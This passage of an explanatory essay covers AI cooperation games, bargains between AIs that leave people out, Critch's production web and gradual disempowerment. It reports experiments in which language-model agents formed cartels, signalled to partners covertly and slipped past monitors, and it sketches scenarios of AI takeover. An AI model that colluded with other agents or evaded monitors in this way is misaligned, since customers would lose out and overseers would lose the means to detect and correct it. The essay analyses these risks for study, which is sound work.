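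In his version, four billion people have a fatal disease. Only substance S can cure it, and people can produce S only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which wants S for paperclips. The two sides have never dealt with each other before and never will again. Each gets one chance to seize extra S, but doing so destroys some of the substance.

| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser seizes |
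|---|---|---|
| **People cooperate** | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | No lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| **People seize** | 3 billion lives saved, no paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

Hardly anyone would give up a billion lives for two paperclips, and the maximiser cares as little about the lives as people do about its paperclips. As in Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by seizing S whatever the other does, but if both seize it, both do worse than if they had cooperated.

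One reader of *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* argued that people should defect and seize the substance, the standard answer in game theory, because they can't negotiate with the maximiser or affect its choice. Yudkowsky doesn't say in the post what he would do, and he pointed out in the comments that he had never said he would defect.

#### When enemies gain by cooperating

If the two sides expected to meet again, each could threaten to stop cooperating for good after a betrayal. Let δ be the discount factor from one meeting to the next, and count each billion lives or each paperclip as one point. Permanent cooperation earns each side 2 points per meeting, worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. A side that seizes the substance gets 3 now and 1 at every later meeting, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more, so two sides that are patient enough could cooperate indefinitely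 without goodwill.

A single meeting could be enough for cooperation if each side could see what the other was going to do. Suppose the maximiser can inspect people's plans and matches their choice with probability p. People can then expect to save 2p billion lives by cooperating, and p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p, billion by seizing the substance. They should cooperate if p is above 0.75.

Computer programs could also read each other's code before they choose. A simple program might cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but this wouldn't help a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser, whose code would differ. A more flexible program could cooperate whenever it could prove that the other would cooperate with it. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) used Löb's theorem, which is about what formal systems can prove,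 to study games between programs.

A real AI might find it much harder to reveal its goal. If the goal is encoded in billions of numbers, another AI may be unable to find it. Even if an AI shows a rival its code, it can't easily prove that it runs that code. The two could avoid this problem by jointly building a third AI to enforce their agreement, if both could check its design.

#### How people could be left out

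A bargain between AIs could prevent a war and still be terrible for people. Suppose two AIs each control 45 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 10. If the AIs can take the people's share without a fight and split it, each ends up with 50 per cent.

One AI could instead side with the people against its rival. Say this alliance has a 55 per cent chance of winning, a war would destroy a fifth of everything, and the people want to keep their 10. The AI could then expect 0.55 × (80 − 10), or 38.5. Even if the people asked for nothing, it could expect only 44, which is less than it would get by joining its rival.

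The people become the better allies if they can raise the chance of victory above about 71 per cent, for instance because they control the rival's power supply. Being weak doesn't necessarily exclude them from a bargain, but they need something that could decide the outcome. They are also at a disadvantage in negotiations, because two AIs might be able to show each other their code to prove that they would keep a promise, which people can't do.

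The two AIs could also agree to tax people equally heavily, which would end the competition that protects people in Thompson's "market for theft".

### What groups of AI agents do now

Language models already collude in experiments. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites market simulations in which AI agents divided up the goods for sale or reduced competition without being told to. Each agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, and customers lost out. A developer who tested each agent alone might find nothing wrong, because the problem arose only when the agents interacted.

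Agents can also find partners without attracting much attention. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) reports that agents recognised willing partners from clues in ordinary public discussion, sometimes without having been told to give any signal, and that monitors who could read the whole conversation missed many of these exchanges.

Bans alone may not prevent collusion when agents are under pressure to get results, according to a finding cited in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026). The paper compares the internal states of several models, since the evidence of collusion may lie in how those states relate and not in any single model. Pierucci and colleagues propose something closer to a legal system, with rules about what each agent may do, records that others can check, and penalties that outweigh the gains from breaking the rules.

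These studies weaken the case for relying on one AI to watch another, but they don't show that AIs will band together against people. In the vending tests, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels, while Claude Opus 5 broke truces with its competitors. Both models seem to have treated other AIs as a means to make money, and an agent that colludes for that reason might also inform on its partners if doing so were profitable.

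### The production web

People could also lose control without any AI, or alliance of AIs, planning it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how ordinary competition between companies might lead to this.

In Critch's scenario, software first helps managers make decisions and soon does most of their work. Companies that use it negotiate faster and make more money, so their competitors adopt it too. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, electricity and manufacturing start to trade mostly with each other. Together they can make everything they need, including robots and better software. Critch calls this group a production web.

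For a while, people prosper. Goods are cheap and plentiful, and redundant workers get generous payments. This makes the companies hard to challenge in court, because competition cases depend mainly on showing harm to consumers. The companies also replace ordinary money with digital currencies, which leaves regulators few records to examine. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

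Critch tells the story several ways to show that the details matter little. Software may replace engineers before managers, and banks may automate instead of being bypassed. In one version, countries that regulate the companies strictly fall behind those that don't, and then relax their rules. Critch compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who keep going even if one wanders off, no matter who leads. Shutting down one company would likewise achieve little if its competitors took over its business.

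The fastest version also includes a bargain that leaves people out. Three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid fighting, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and each expands within its own.

#### Why the owners get nothing

Critics objected that an AI that served its company's shareholders would spend some of the profits on keeping them alive and would warn them well before the oxygen ran out. On this view, the companies' AIs have goals their owners never wanted, so the disaster comes mainly from the familiar problem of misaligned AI and only secondarily from competition.

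Critch replied that the trouble could build up slowly. A board might meet its AI chief executive often at first, then less often because competitors were moving faster. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but any board that did so alone would fall behind. The critics answered that an AI which keeps its board happy while drifting further from what the board wants is a standard example of misalignment.

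They also doubted that companies would gain much by neglecting people. Suppose one group of owners reinvests 95 per cent of its income and spends the rest on human welfare, while everyone else reinvests 99 per cent. If each side's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share it reinvests, the first group's wealth will have grown about 6,900-fold by the time the others' has grown 10,000-fold. The first group would lose ground slowly enough to still own a large part of the economy. A few powerful governments could also force the whole industry to slow down if their own AI advisers warned them that everyone was about to die.

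Loyal AIs would prevent most versions of this disaster, as the critics say, but competition could lead companies to use AIs without first establishing that they are loyal. A company that spends two extra years testing its AI may lose its customers to a competitor that doesn't, and the calculation about reinvestment doesn't include that loss.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to governments and culture. It notes that people influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also because the institutions can't function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think most people underestimate this second kind of influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

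In the United States, wages and other payments for work make up about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies therefore need people both as workers and as customers. If AI does the work, most of that money no longer goes to workers. Workers then have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what workers want.

Governments have needed people to pay taxes, serve in armies and run offices. This gave even undemocratic rulers reasons to educate their citizens and keep them reasonably content. A state funded by taxes from AI companies and policed by AI would have much less reason to do so. Harmful ideologies have also depended on living followers, which limited how much damage they could do before they died out, but an ideology that spread among AIs would not have that limit.

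Losses in one area make the others harder to protect. People might vote to tax AI companies and share out the money, but the companies could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

People could become richer throughout much of this process. Suppose they start with 90 per cent of the world's income, and AI systems, or companies that no person really controls, have the other 10. People's income then grows by 3 per cent a year and the AIs' by 30 per cent. After twenty years people's income is 81 per cent higher, but their share of the total has fallen to about 8 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

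It can turn into absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. In the example, total income has grown about 21-fold. If the price of land has risen as much, people's income buys only about an eleventh as much land as before. They could own excellent entertainment systems but be unable to afford food. An AI economy could acquire the land legally by outbidding them.

#### Whether people would let it happen

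In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that might slow or reverse the decline. Jedlička thinks they treat technology as if it developed by itself while society slid towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In reality, people form movements, defend their interests and change their minds.

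People also react to what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and it may fail even if it was sound. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to take everyone's job could set off strikes, bans or violent conflict long before AI did so. Jedlička calls such a sudden social break a "social singularity" and thinks it could change the course of AI development.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competitors to displace the companies and officials who resist, and they think AI could make it harder for people to organise. But Jedlička is right that they explain in much more detail why resistance would fail than how it might succeed. A country whose voters still controlled the police and the courts could make many kinds of automation illegal, and other countries might follow if the results were popular.

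Resistance could also backfire. A government that feared unrest might buy AI surveillance sooner, and one that feared a foreign rival might scrap safety rules. Jedlička sees a much wider range of possible futures than steady decline alone, but doesn't predict a happy ending.

Loyal AI advisers might help people keep control by warning them early that they are losing it. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that it is not enough for each AI to do what its designers intend. An AI that serves a government faithfully may not help citizens who want to limit that government's power, and one that serves a company may help it lobby against a tax everyone else needs. These examples show the limits of loyalty better than the production web does, because the AIs' owners benefit while other people lose out.

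### Assumptions dropped and added

Neither account needs anything like Bostrom's factory AI, but both still need some of the conditions that make it dangerous.

| Assumption in the paperclip story | Production web | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has one unlimited goal | Dropped; competition drives production | Dropped; many AIs have ordinary goals |
| The goal lasts | Dropped; goals can drift | Dropped |
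| The goal leads the AI to seek power | Dropped as a plan; companies protect their factories | Dropped; people hand over power bit by bit |
| The AI can do without the human economy | Kept, for the companies as a group | Kept, once AI replaces most work |
| Taking brings more than trading | Changed; companies trade with each other and stop serving people | Changed; AIs outbid people |
| Nobody stops it | Kept | Kept |

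Both accounts also assume that competition stays so fierce that anyone who keeps people in charge falls behind, and that companies and countries can't agree on limits that would protect them all. These assumptions concern human institutions at least as much as AI, and people can make them less likely to hold through enforceable treaties, taxes or laws that require human control.

A gradual loss of control could also make it easier for a maximiser to take over. Multicore and colleagues suggest that if AI already largely ran society, an AI of roughly human ability might take over the rest with some fairly narrow trick. It would not need to invent molecular manufacturing first, because the robot mines and factories would already be running.
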